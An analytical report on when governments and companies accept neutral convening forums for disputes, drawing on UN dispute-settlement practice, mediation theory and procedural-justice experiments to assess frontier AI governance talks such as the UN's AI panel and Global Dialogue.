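# Whether the parties to a technology dispute accept a neutral forum, and what this means for frontier AI talks

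## What a convening body is and how it differs from a tribunal

A convening body is an outsider that invites governments or companies to discuss a technology dispute and runs the meeting, but has no power to decide the dispute. A tribunal decides who is right, even if it cannot enforce its decision. Parties do not always trust this difference, so a state or company willing to talk to its rival may still turn down a neutral forum because it expects a judgment at the end. That fear may be stronger or weaker depending on the body's mandate (what it is allowed to do under its founding text) and its composition (who sits in it, who chose them, who chairs it and who pays). This matters in practice for frontier AI, the most capable AI models of the day, as the UN and other organisations set up forums to discuss how to govern the technology.

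A government can object to a forum and still attend it, as the United States did in 2026. In February it voted against appointing the 40 members of the UN's new scientific panel on AI. Its representative called the panel and its sister forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a "significant overreach", according to the United Nations' press account, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. In July it sent a White House adviser to the Dialogue, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Whether that counts as accepting the forum depends on what "accepting" means and on what the Dialogue can do to a government that attends.

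### From good offices to a court

Diplomats have long had names for the things a third party can do in a dispute. The United Nations' *Handbook on the Peaceful Settlement of Disputes between States* (1992), a guide for governments without large legal departments, covers all of them. Ranked by the third party's power over the outcome, they look roughly like this:

| Role | What the third party does | Who controls the procedure | Who controls the decision |
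|---|---|---|---|
| Good offices | Carries messages and brings the parties to the table | The parties, who can refuse the offer | The parties |
| Mediation | Also puts forward its own proposals | The parties and the mediator, any of whom can end it | The parties |
| Fact-finding (inquiry) | Investigates and reports | The commission, within terms that the parties or an international organisation set | The commission decides what to report; the parties usually decide what to do about it |
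| Conciliation | Investigates, then recommends terms | The commission, which usually writes its own rules | The parties, under most treaties |
| Arbitration | Issues a binding award | The parties choose the arbitrators and agree the terms; the arbitrators run the case | The arbitrators |
| Adjudication | Issues a binding judgment | A standing court | The court |

Good offices are weak by design. The Pact of Bogotá, a 1948 treaty among American states, requires whoever offers good offices to take no further action once the parties are talking directly. A mediator also drafts terms, but under the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 the mediator's role ends as soon as a party or the mediator declares that the proposals have failed. Arbitration and adjudication, by contrast, both bind the parties. In arbitration, states pick their own arbitrators for the one dispute, whereas a court such as the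 International Court of Justice already has its judges.

Fact-finding and conciliation are harder to classify, because whether their results bind the parties depends largely on the mandate and not on the procedure's name. Under the 1907 Hague Convention, a commission of inquiry only states the facts and leaves the parties completely free to decide what happens next. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea provides for an inquiry whose findings of fact are conclusive unless the parties agree otherwise. Conciliators normally only make recommendations, but the founders of the Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States agreed in 1981 to treat a conciliation commission's recommendations as final and binding.

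One could also rank inquiry above mediation, although the UN's lawyers discuss inquiry first and a pure inquiry proposes no settlement. A mediator's proposal lapses when a party rejects it, but a finding (a published statement about facts or fault that a party may dislike) stays in print whatever the party does. To a government deciding whether to take part, the power to publish findings therefore looks greater than the power to propose a settlement.

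The line between a convening body and a tribunal therefore falls in the middle of the table, and an inquiry can be on either side of it. A commission that only reports how a ship sank does not judge anyone. But the United Nations also lists determining whether treaty violations alleged by the parties took place as a possible task for an inquiry, and a commission with that task decides who is right, even if its report is not binding.

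### How a host becomes a judge

A body can move up this order without anyone signing a new treaty, most easily by publishing something. The United Nations concedes that it can be difficult to say when good offices ended and mediation began.

Whoever summarizes a meeting chooses what goes into the summary, which can later become a proposal. In July 2025 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, held a one-day AI governance meeting in Geneva. Its two chairs, an Emirati regulator and France's AI envoy, summarized the discussion under their own names in the *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025). The ITU then reprinted their summary as "Ten Pillars for AI Governance" in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) and suggested it as an input to the UN's own Dialogue in 2026.

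The UN Dialogue is on a similar path. In its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), governments asked the two Co-Chairs of each session to identify the main topics and draft a summary. In their summary of the July 2026 session, published as the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Co-Chairs wrote that they had "observed four areas of emerging convergence". This is a mild claim, but it is the Co-Chairs' own claim about what governments agree on. For the second session, in 2027, the new Co-Chairs must consult governments in order to agree "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. A government that came to Geneva to exchange views therefore faces something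 closer to a negotiation in New York, as the resolution provided from the start.

A convening body that drafts an agreement becomes a mediator rather than just a host. During the 1962 dispute between the Netherlands and Indonesia over West New Guinea, the UN Secretary-General asked a "moderator" to run secret, informal talks solely to draft an agenda for formal negotiations. According to the United Nations, the moderator realised that being effective would have meant working out the agreement itself in those talks. The two tasks are hard to separate because sides that cannot agree on an agenda are often already arguing about the substance.

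Making a finding of fault is the largest step from convening toward acting as a tribunal. In July 1987, during the Iran–Iraq war, the UN Security Council called on both governments to cooperate with the Secretary-General's mediation. In the same resolution, it asked him to explore, in consultation with them, having an impartial body inquire into responsibility for the conflict. From then on, each government was dealing with a mediator who might also help set up an inquiry that could blame it.

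Treaty drafters have anticipated this, and many of their safeguards restrict publication. Under the 1907 Hague Convention, a commission of inquiry meets in private and may publish its minutes and documents only with the parties' consent. Some conciliation treaties even forbid the record of a failed conciliation to mention whether the commissioners were unanimous. The UN's AI panel has a softer safeguard. The General Assembly asked it for a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and Tanner and colleagues write that its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies in the first report because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. A body can therefore also choose to limit its own role, though a party deciding whether to attend has to rely partly on trust that it will.

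### Neutral in what respect

People who call a forum neutral may be referring to its host country, chair, membership or funding. A forum can be neutral in one of these respects but not in another.

The host country is the most visible of them. *Why does Switzerland host peace talks?* (Wong Sak Hoi, 2026) calls Switzerland "a perennial backdrop for peace talks", and parties choose such a place so that neither side is at home. Alternating between the parties' capitals can have a similar effect. The UN Dialogue alternates between Geneva and New York, and its next session is in New York on 3–4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. That session will therefore be held in one of the two leading AI powers.

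It matters who chooses the chair. In a classic conciliation, the two parties, or the conciliators they have appointed, choose the chair jointly, so each side has something close to a veto. For the UN Dialogue, the President of the General Assembly appoints two Co-Chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. In 2026 they were the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. This arrangement carefully balances rich and poor countries, but it does nothing in particular to reassure the United States and China about each other.

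Membership raises the same difficulty. Conciliation commissions usually give the opposing sides equal numbers of seats, with each party naming one member of three or two of five. The 40 members of the UN's AI panel instead serve in their personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The United States and China can therefore hold at most four seats between them, although they have roughly 75% and 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to Tanner and colleagues' summary of the panel's own report. Serving in a personal capacity does not remove every suspicion. Ukraine supported the panel but told the General Assembly that it had serious reservations about one expert, a Russian nominee, because of his links with Russian state institutions. The American complaint was mainly about the panel's mandate.

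When states set up an inquiry or a conciliation by treaty, they usually share the costs equally, according to the United Nations. The AI panel and the Dialogue rely on existing UN resources and voluntary contributions. The General Assembly invites these contributions from states, foundations and the private sector on condition that they are public, so an AI company could help pay for a meeting about AI companies.

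### Acceptance in five steps

Acceptance sounds like a yes or a no. It is more useful to break it into five things that a party does or does not do:

1. It consents to the creation of the forum, or at least lets it go ahead.
2. It attends.
3. It picks a level of delegate. For the July Dialogue the United Arab Emirates chose a minister of state, as its news agency reported in WAM's *On behalf of UAE President, Omar Sultan Al Olama participates* (2026). China spoke through its ambassador to the UN in Geneva, and the United States through a senior adviser.
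4. It supplies information that the forum could not easily get elsewhere.
5. It uses the output, for instance by adopting a recommendation or changing its conduct after a finding.

States have often separated these steps on purpose. Under the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, a state can be required to go through conciliation in some kinds of dispute but remain free to reject the conciliators' recommendations. Members of the International Labour Organization have three months after a commission of inquiry reports to state whether they accept its recommendations, so the fifth step is a separate formal act. For the fourth step, the states that signed the 1907 Hague Convention promised to give arbitral tribunals information "as fully as they consider possible", which leaves a reluctant party plenty of room to withhold it.

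States may agree to create a body and then never use it. In 1949 the UN General Assembly provided for a Panel for Inquiry and Conciliation, and by 1961 fifteen member states had named people to serve on it. The United Nations reported in 1992 that no one had used it. In 1961 the Assembly set up a conciliation commission for the Congo, but the Congolese government never called on it.

A party can mix the steps because they cost different things. Letting a forum come into being is cheap if it cannot bind anyone. Attending lets a government hear its rivals and perhaps influence the summary, and a junior delegate lets it do so without lending the meeting much prestige. Information is another matter, since nobody can take it back once it is out. Using the output concedes that the forum had some business producing it. (Why a party might refuse even the cheap steps is a puzzle with a literature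 of its own.)

On this reading, the American record is less contradictory than it looks. The UN General Assembly adopted the founding resolution without a vote in August 2025, so the United States allowed the forum to be created, which is weaker than endorsing it. It then opposed the appointments to the panel but attended the Dialogue with a working-level delegation. The fourth step hardly arose, because the panel's job is to synthesise existing research and it cannot demand anything from anyone.

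### Whose acceptance counts

A target party is a state or company whose conduct the talks are meant to change. For a frontier AI forum, the obvious target parties are the United States, China and the frontier AI developers (the companies that build the most capable models). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were all invited to the G7 leaders' summit in France in June 2026, which suggests that governments now consider them important.

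Companies don't fit easily into the scheme above. The UN's handbook is mostly about disputes between states, and the older treaties it describes were written for cases where the party giving consent also controls the conduct. In frontier AI, companies hold much of the relevant information. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in a July 2026 policy discussion complained that outsiders can see little of how developers handle risk internally, beyond the safety documents the companies choose to publish. A government could do everything in its own power and still have little information to supply.

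Most of the states at the Geneva meeting build no frontier models and want to take part for other reasons. The South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement from an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asks for financing and for help building AI capacity. *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), UN publicity reposted by EIN Presswire, promises that these countries will take part with full standing, "not as observers". It also says that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first in the consultations before the meeting, while most other groups put safety first.

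China is a target party, but it talks like one of these states. Its ambassador called the UN the main channel for AI governance and spoke about closing the gap between countries, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *中方代表在联合国人工智能治理全球对话首次会议上发言* (2026). Praising the forum on those terms commits Beijing to little, because capacity-building requires nothing of Chinese developers. Attendance figures need similar care. CADE, a civil-society project, counts delegations from 163 countries in Geneva in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, but nearly all of them came from governments with no frontier developer to restrain.

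## Theory: when refusing a neutral forum is the better choice

A government with no frontier developer to restrain risks little by attending an AI forum. A party that the forum would restrain has more to lose, so it can be sensible for that party to stay away even if it wants an agreement. Most of the theory on this comes from the study of wars and peace talks, where the third parties are usually diplomats trying to prevent or stop a fight.

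### A rule for attending

A party weighing an invitation could use a rule like this one. It attends if

aG + r > qL + c

Here a is the chance that the talks produce an agreement, G is what the party would gain from one, and r is the harm from refusing in public, which the party avoids by attending. The terms that favour refusing are q, the chance of an adverse finding, L, the loss from such a finding, and c, the burden of attending. The rule is an illustration and not taken from any published model, and the numbers below are arbitrary.

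Take a party with a = 0.2, G = 30, r = 2, q = 0.4, L = 25 and c = 1. Attending brings it 0.2 × 30 + 2 = 8 and costs it 0.4 × 25 + 1 = 11, so it refuses. It does so even though an agreement would be worth more (30) than a finding would cost (25), because a finding is twice as likely. Changes to the forum's design can change the answer:

| Forum | a | q | aG + r | qL + c | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
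| As first proposed | 0.2 | 0.4 | 8 | 11 | Refuse |
| With parity | 0.2 | 0.2 | 8 | 6 | Attend |
| With a mandate that bars findings | 0.2 | 0.05 | 8 | 2.25 | Attend |
| With the same bar, but agreement less likely | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.5 | 2.25 | Attend |

Giving each side half the seats lowers q when a finding needs a majority, because at least one person on the party's own side then has to vote for it. A chair with a casting vote removes much of this protection, so the parties argue over who picks the chair. Barring the forum from making findings lowers q further, but not to zero, because a chair's summary or a leak can still do damage.

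In the last row, the ban on findings also makes the talks less useful, perhaps because nobody can settle the disputed facts. The expected gain from agreement (aG) falls from 6 to 1.5, but the party still attends. It would attend even if the chance of agreement were one in a hundred, because avoiding the embarrassment of refusal is almost reason enough to go. Full attendance at a forum like this is therefore weak evidence that anyone expects a result. The party comes out ahead by only 1.25, compared with 2 in the forum with parity, so it would prefer parity if someone offered it.

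### What lies behind the terms

The most obvious worry is losing control of the decision, which makes L much larger in arbitration than in mediation. Horner, Morelli and Squintani compare mediation, arbitration and direct peace talks, starting from the problem that sovereign states cannot credibly give someone else the power to decide. But a ruling that a state can ignore may still hurt it. Rauchhaus (2006), in *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management*, speculates that international courts may sometimes make fighting more likely, because a court can endorse one side's claims completely and propose a settlement that is not politically viable.

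States have sometimes created a formal body and then kept control by bypassing it. The charter of the Organization of African Unity, founded in 1963, provided for a permanent commission of mediation, conciliation and arbitration. *International Mediation* (Zartman and Touval, 1985) reports that the members never activated it and instead used ad hoc committees and meetings of heads of state. It also reports that the Organization of American States did best when it worked informally, without compulsion, and on matters outside its members' vital interests.

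A party may also fear that the mandate will grow. Suppose it likes the forum in the last row of the table but sees an even chance that the members will later let the forum publish findings, which would return q to 0.4. The average q is then 0.225, the expected loss from attending rises from 2.25 to about 6.6, and the party refuses. A safeguard therefore works only to the extent that the party expects it to last. Outsiders sometimes have their own interest in a larger role. Zartman and Touval note that mediators tend to seek terms that let them keep a say in relations between the two sides. The fear can be reasonable, as in the Iran–Iraq war, when one UN resolution combined mediation with a possible inquiry into blame.

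Accepting a forum can also set a precedent that hurts a party in a later dispute. Zartman and Touval write that when the Soviet Union mediated between India and Pakistan at Tashkent in 1966, it aimed partly to set a precedent that might justify its future involvement in the region. A party that foresees this should include the harm from later disputes in L. If that raises L from 25 to 40, the party would lose 9 and gain 8 even in the forum with parity.

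The outside option lowers G, which should include only what the forum adds to what the party could get without it. If direct talks with its rival would secure half of the 30, G is 15, and the forum with parity brings 5, which is less than its cost of 6. So the parties with the best access to each other have the least reason to use a third party, and these are often the parties that matter most.

Fey and Ramsay conclude that a mediator, whichever side it favours, adds nothing to direct talks unless it has its own source of information. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, explains part of the reason. A party that would bluff to its rival about its willingness to fight will tell the mediator the same thing if it expects the mediator to pass the message on. The mediator has to discount what it hears, so the bluffing problem remains. To be useful, a mediator therefore needs to get information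 elsewhere, for example by researching the dispute, talking to third parties or using intelligence services.

This links a forum's usefulness to its danger. An outsider with independent knowledge may reveal what a party wants to hide, such as that it is bluffing or, for a company, how its product works. One private remark to the rival is enough to cause this harm, even without a published finding, so the harm belongs in c. In the forum with parity, a party refuses once c rises above 3. The rule's main weakness here is that it treats a as separate from q and c, although giving a forum better information may raise all three.

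Finally, r depends on who issues the invitation and on how other people interpret a refusal. Zartman and Touval list several harms from rejecting a mediator, including worse relations with the would-be mediator and a longer, more damaging conflict. Turning down a great power is therefore riskier than turning down a small institute. If everyone expects honest parties to attend, an absence looks like guilt, and even a party with something to hide may feel it has to come. If people instead take refusal as a sign that a party is strong enough not to need a deal, r can be negative. The same forum could therefore be full or empty depending on what its invitees expect of one another.

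### Whether the mediator should be neutral

Scholars disagree about whether a neutral mediator solves these problems, partly because they expect the mediator to do different jobs and partly because they use "neutral" in different senses. The argument for a neutral mediator is that a party has less reason to fear an adverse finding from someone who favours neither side.

Kydd examines a common task for mediators, persuading one side to make a concession because the other will otherwise fight. In 1982, after Argentina had invaded the Falkland Islands, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig sent an envoy to warn General Galtieri that Britain would fight and that the United States would support it. Galtieri answered, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig sympathized with Britain and would have had reason to give it even if it were false. In 1999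 Russia, which was friendly to Serbia, told President Milošević to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously, and he accepted NATO's latest proposals. Kydd thinks Milošević believed the Russians because they were on his side, but also cites a rival account in which Russia no longer shared Milošević's preferences and the invasion threat mattered little.

In his model, a holder has most of a disputed good, and a challenger might fight for more. Only the challenger knows how much fighting would harm it. The mediator gets imperfect information about this and sends the holder a message, which may be true or false. The holder then makes an offer, and the challenger either accepts it or fights.

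A mediator who cares only about peace will always say that the challenger is tough, so the holder ignores the warning even when it is true. The mediator's incentive to lie can be seen by applying Kydd's formulas to the values in his figures, where the holder has 60% of the good and a 40% chance of winning a fight, and the mediator's tip is right 60% of the time. If the tip is that the challenger probably won't fight and the mediator reports this honestly, the holder offers to keep half of the good, and the chance of conflict is 20%. If the mediator instead says that the challenger is tough and the holder believes it, the holder offers to keep only about 42%, and the chance of conflict drops to about 3%.

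A mediator who also wants the holder to do well has a reason not to exaggerate the danger. With the same numbers, and if a fight would hurt the mediator as much as the holder, that reason is strong enough only if the mediator cares at least 78% as much about the holder's share as the holder does. Above about 138%, the mediator is, in Kydd's phrase, "more royalist than the king" and will hide real dangers to discourage a concession.

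That is a very partisan mediator, and it is hard to see why the challenger would agree to one. In the published model, neither side can reject the mediator, so the model explains whom a party will believe but not whom both parties will accept. Kydd also admits that it isolates one tactic out of many and makes the mediator look more like an adviser. Good mediators of this kind should be rare, because they need to know the other side well, and people who know a government well, as Haig knew the British, often come to sympathise with it.

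Neutrality does better when the problem is mistrust. *The Honest Broker* (Kydd 2005), the working paper behind a 2006 article, models two parties who would both gain from cooperating but who each fear that the other will take advantage. Mutual cooperation is worth 1 to each party and mutual refusal is worth 0. If one party cooperates and the other cheats, the first loses a fixed amount and the cheater gains an amount that only it knows. The mediator has some information about how both behaved before and privately tells each whether to trust the other.

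These messages matter because trust changes what a party is willing to risk. With Kydd's example value of 0.2 for the loss from cooperating alone, a party that sees an 80% chance that the other will cooperate does the same unless cheating would bring it more than 0.95. If it sees only a 30% chance, that limit falls to about 0.53, so more parties defect.

Kydd proves that in a one-off mediation, the mediator can be honest with both sides only if it prefers no deal to a deal that either side breaks at the other's expense. A mediator that only wants a deal will say that both sides can be trusted, so neither has reason to believe it. A mediator that favours one party can honestly warn it about the other, but has a reason to urge the other to cooperate whatever the risk. When the two sides are bargaining over a settlement, a mediator has the preferences it needs to be honest with both if it favours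 a middle outcome and is not desperate to avoid conflict.

In the repeated version of the model, the parties never rehire a mediator who has vouched for someone who then cheats. The prospect of losing future work can keep a mildly biased mediator honest, but not a strongly biased one. Kydd contrasts President Clinton at Camp David in 2000, who had much to gain from a settlement and little prospect of another such chance, with UN mediators and the Scandinavian countries, which could have a reputation to protect. This is an argument for using a standing body rather than a single summit, but only where people find out about cheating, because otherwise the mediator who vouched for the cheat loses nothing.

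Rauchhaus returns to the question of who would fight and finds that impartial mediators generally do better than biased ones. Much of the apparent conflict with Kydd's earlier result comes from different definitions. In Kydd's 2003 model, an unbiased mediator does not care which settlement the parties reach. Rauchhaus's impartial mediator prefers an outcome between the two settlements under consideration. As Kydd points out, both find that a mediator who only wants to avoid war is ineffective. In these models, then, it can help a mediator to want a balanced result, but having no stake is a handicap.

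Rauchhaus's model assumes that the parties know what the mediator wants, which is its main weakness for anyone designing a forum. He suggests that later studies add uncertainty about this. Real parties often have to guess, as Ukraine did when it objected to a Russian nominee to the UN's AI panel because of the nominee's institutional links.

Zartman and Touval argue instead that parties accept a mediator because it can produce an attractive outcome, whether or not it is neutral. Pakistan accepted Soviet mediation in 1966 even though the Soviet Union had earlier supported India. In the Rhodesian conflict of the 1970s, both sides complained that the British and American mediators favoured the enemy, but accepted them because neither felt able to win the war. Zartman and Touval argue that a mediator's leverage comes from the parties' need for a solution, its ability to shift its support between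 them, and side payments.

In the attendance rule, leverage raises a and perhaps r but does not change q. If a powerful host raised the chance of agreement above 0.3, the party that refused the original forum would attend it without any reform, with q still at 0.4. A convening body with no money and no power over either side cannot do this. Less important subjects may be an exception. Zartman and Touval think the International Committee of the Red Cross manages with little leverage because governments seem to regard the humanitarian issues it handles as secondary.

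Their evidence is less solid than the confident tone suggests. They rely on histories of successful mediation and eight case studies, which cannot show how often parties turned a mediator down or why. It is also easy to say afterwards that an accepted mediator must have offered something attractive. (How these ideas do against larger sets of disputes is a separate matter.)

Later theories allow for limited bias. *Biased Mediation*, unlike Kydd's 2003 article, models the choice of mediator. In its model, parties accept a biased mediator when they know significantly different things and the bias is not too high, and such a mediator can then be as effective as an unbiased one. *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, by Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, looks at other sources of credibility and suggests that democratic governments make more believable mediators because their media are more likely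 to catch them lying. Salamanca (2023) argues in *Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution* that the right design depends on how opposed the parties are and how much they gain by misrepresenting what they know.

It therefore seems best to choose a mediator according to the message it must deliver. An outsider sympathetic to a government should be the one to tell it that its rival is serious, while a mediator who dislikes cheating by either side is better at vouching for both. A body with equal numbers of people close to each side could do some of both, since each party would hear unwelcome news from someone it trusts. Parity therefore has a benefit beyond lowering q. These models largely do not cover a pure host, which passes on no information and whose neutrality matters mainly because it might one day write something down.

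### Trading membership, scope and control

Governments can also bargain over a forum's design before they agree to take part. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) offers a general account of such bargains, in which goal-seeking states choose an institution's features to solve a particular problem of cooperation. These features are membership, scope (the issues it covers), centralization of tasks, control over decisions and flexibility. The choice depends on how many actors there are, how they would divide the gains, how hard it is to enforce a deal and how uncertain they are.

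Under the attendance rule, a nervous party can lower its risk in several ways, each with a drawback. It could insist on a small membership that excludes its critics, but refusing a small forum's invitation may carry little penalty, which lowers r. It could demand a veto over every report, but its rival will want one too, and the forum may then agree on very little.

Narrowing the scope helps only if the party drops the right subject. Suppose the party removes half the agenda from the original forum, halving both G and L. It now gains 5 and loses 6 by attending, so it still refuses. If it instead removes one sensitive topic that accounts for most of the danger but little of the benefit, so that G is 25 and L is 10, it gains 7 and loses 5 by attending. Leaving one topic out of a forum on a disputed technology might therefore help more than giving the forum a vaguer mandate on everything.

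The rational-design account assumes that states choose a design because it suits the problem. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, grants that states try to do this but calls such explanations "weak and incomplete" for the growth of informal bodies. Bargaining power is an obvious addition. If a forum would be pointless without a particular state or company, that party can hold out for a weaker mandate or a friendlier chair, and may get them even if this makes the forum less effective. A party that the others can do without has to accept the forum as it is or stay out.

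## Experiments and dispute statistics on consent to third parties

If parties refuse a forum because they fear losing control of the decision, people in a dispute should generally prefer a mediator to a judge. Psychologists have tested this since the early 1970s, mostly by giving students an invented quarrel and asking how they would like to settle it. Political scientists have counted what governments did in real disputes. Neither is a clean test, because the students had little to lose and the governments chose which disputes to submit to a third party.

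### Students who would let someone else decide

The social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker collected many of the early experiments in *Procedural Justice* (1975). In one of them, participants chose how much control a third party should have over the settlement of a conflict. According to Diamond and Zeisel's *Book Review*, participants wanted the third party to have more control when time was short, when there was already a standard for deciding, and when they were competing rather than depending on each other. *Some Determinants of Preference for Modes of Conflict Resolution* (LaTour, Houlden and colleagues, 1976) varied the same three conditions and offered five procedures. Participants generally preferred arbitration, according to Shestowsky's (2014) review of this research. The parties to frontier AI talks are competing and perhaps short of time, but they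 don't have much of an agreed standard for an arbitrator to apply.

The psychologist Diamond and the law professor Zeisel were not convinced. The experiment's rules prohibited compromise, although most lawsuits end in compromise. Without that option, anyone who wants to end a dispute needs a third party to decide it. Diplomats can nearly always compromise or postpone the question, so this result probably exaggerates how much they would want an arbitrator.

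Pauline Houlden and colleagues (1978) distinguished two kinds of control that a party might want to keep. Process control is the power to determine what evidence and arguments the third party hears, and decision control is the freedom to accept or reject the outcome. Each independently affected which procedures people preferred, and the most popular combination resembled arbitration, in which the parties present their own cases and an outsider decides.

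Welsh (2002), in *Disputants' Decision Control in Court-Connected Mediation*, points out that control over the decision mattered more to the people cast as third parties in that experiment than to those cast as litigants, and that only the third parties thought a procedure would be fairer if the third party had a lot of control. The officials who design a forum are closer to the third parties than to the litigants, so they may overrate how fair their own authority looks to the governments and companies they invite.

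### The same quarrel in Chapel Hill and Hamburg

The most detailed of these experiments suggests that the preference for arbitration depended partly on location. In *Procedure*, LaTour, Houlden and colleagues recruited 128 students at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and 128 in Hamburg. At each site, 96 undergraduates played the disputants and 32 law students played the third party, though some of the Hamburg disputants were still at school.

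In the dispute, Zemp accused Adams of assault, and Adams pleaded self-defence. The winner would get five dollars or the equivalent in marks. Ten statements of evidence favoured Zemp and four favoured Adams. A third of the undergraduates knew they would be Zemp, a third knew they would be Adams, and the rest would find out only after choosing a procedure. Each student received 12 cards describing 12 procedures, which ranged from a judge running everything to bargaining between the two sides alone. Half the students at each site then said how similar the procedures were and how much they would like to use each one. The other half rated the procedures' features, such as fairness and speed.

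Students in both countries saw the procedures in much the same way. They mostly noticed whether a third party controlled the decision, but they disagreed about whether this was good. Chapel Hill students most liked an adversary trial, in which each side has a lawyer and a judge decides, and least liked bargaining. Hamburg students most liked mediation with a representative for each side, and least liked an active judge with a single investigator. They liked having a third party listen, explore the issues and suggest solutions, but didn't want that person to decide. LaTour and colleagues speculate that Germany's experience before 1945 had made young Germans wary of authority, but they had no data to test this.

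The American result is also weaker than it looks from the averages. The Chapel Hill students who already knew they were Zemp or Adams showed no significant preference for or against third-party control over the decision. The preference came from the law students playing third parties and from the undergraduates who did not yet know their side, whereas the parties to a real dispute nearly always know theirs.

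In both countries, students also thought a third party with the power to decide would favour Zemp, the side with the better evidence. LaTour and colleagues measured how closely each feature matched the amount of third-party control, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and −1 a perfect opposite. "Favours Zemp" scored 0.97 and "favours Adams" scored −0.99, so a finding would probably go against someone in Adams's position. Fairness scored −0.72, so students tended to consider procedures less fair the more control a third party had over the decision.

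In an earlier experiment by the same group, which LaTour and colleagues summarise, people with weak evidence liked bargaining and adversary trials more than people with strong evidence did, and people with strong evidence were keener on letting an investigator run the case. The differences were modest, and both groups still ranked the adversary trial first and bargaining last. In the two-country experiment, a student's side made no overall difference to preferences, although it affected those for a few procedures in opposite directions at the two sites. There is therefore some evidence that parties with weak cases avoid judges, but it is not very consistent.

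People who did not know how strong their evidence would be preferred procedures they thought would help the weaker side while still letting both sides speak. This is an argument for agreeing on a forum's rules before anyone makes a specific accusation. It may already be late for that in frontier AI, since a government or company with an advanced model has a fair idea of what an inquiry might criticise.

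### Who presents the case and who picks them

Thibaut and Walker also tested features that resemble a forum's composition. In one experiment, they varied how lawyers took part in a hearing. Participants were more satisfied if there were two lawyers instead of one, if a lawyer was aligned with the client rather than the judge, and if the client had chosen the lawyer. Each change raised participants' satisfaction by the same amount, but observers cared only about whether there were two lawyers.

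This evidence does not apply directly to panels, because lawyers are advocates and panel members are not supposed to be. But it suggests that equal numbers may satisfy onlookers sooner than they satisfy the parties, who also want to pick their own people. The UN's AI panel gives governments little opportunity to do so, because the General Assembly appoints its members in their personal capacity.

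Another experiment tried to bias half of its participants by having them first read a series of cases in which the conduct was usually unlawful. All participants then received 50 facts about a new case, half pointing each way. The earlier reading influenced verdicts more when one presenter gave all the facts than when a prosecutor and a defender each gave their own side's. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that people discount what an advocate tells them but are less critical of someone who appears balanced. On this evidence, a party that distrusts a forum's chair might do better to insist on presenting its own facts than to rely on a neutral secretariat's briefing.

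Parties are right to care whether the person deciding has ties to either side. In experiments on mediation followed by arbitration, third parties who belonged to the same group as one disputant favoured that disputant when they arbitrated. Those with ties to neither side or to both imposed balanced settlements. A chair with connections in both Washington and Beijing might therefore be about as impartial as one with none, and easier to find.

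Nearly all of this evidence comes from students, as Lind, Huo and Tyler (1994) note of the original American work, and mainly from students of European descent. Diamond and Zeisel wondered whether college-educated people might be less willing than others to give a third party much power to decide. They also complained that the "inquisitorial" trials in the experiments were sometimes parodies of real European courts. A bigger problem for this report is that the students had to choose between procedures and could not refuse them all, so the results show only what people prefer once they have to settle a dispute.

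### People with real disputes

Real litigants have more at stake, and studies of them have produced conflicting results. RAND, an American research institute, telephoned people whose injury claims in three suburban courts had ended in the previous year. They rated trials and non-binding arbitration fairer than settlement conferences, in which a judge helps the two sides reach a deal. In another study, 132 coal miners described how their grievances had been handled. Those whose grievances went to mediation were more satisfied than those whose grievances went to arbitration. They also felt more control over the outcome and thought the third party fairer.

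Shestowsky suggests that timing may explain some of this disagreement. Many of the experiments that found a preference for arbitration asked people in advance how to resolve an imaginary dispute, while studies that found a preference for mediation usually asked people about something they had already been through. Tyler, Lind and Huo (1999) concluded that people choose a procedure beforehand by how much they expect to get from it, but judge it afterwards by how well it treated them. Courteous treatment is therefore more likely to persuade parties to return to a forum than to accept it the first time.

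Shestowsky therefore surveyed litigants in three American state court systems shortly after their cases were filed. They preferred mediation to most procedures in which a third party judges the case. They were least attracted to arbitration, whether binding or non-binding, according to a summary by the Resolution Systems Institute, an organisation that works on court mediation. Litigants thus seem to fear even judgments they can ignore, which is similar to the worry about published findings.

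The same research project got quite different results when it asked litigants about the features of procedures instead of their names. Litigants preferred a third party to have control, wanted a lawyer to speak for them and liked court rules, according to Resolution Systems Institute's *How Litigants Evaluate the Characteristics of Legal Procedures*. They least liked talking freely with the other side. The two findings may fit together if people want an outsider to run the meeting firmly but do not want an arbitrator's verdict. If so, a convening body could have strict rules of procedure and a weak mandate, and it might be harder than expected to persuade rivals to accept an informal chat. This is a guess, because the word "mediation" may have sounded friendlier than a description of its parts.

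Even people's stated preferences may not predict what they do. In an earlier Chicago survey by Shestowsky and Jeanne Brett, litigants' initial attraction to adjudication or settlement did not predict how their cases ended. The court did not offer mediation and arbitration for the same types of case, which may have distorted the choice. The survey also found that people opposing an organisation were less keen to keep control themselves than people opposing an individual. A party facing a stronger opponent may want the third party to have more power.

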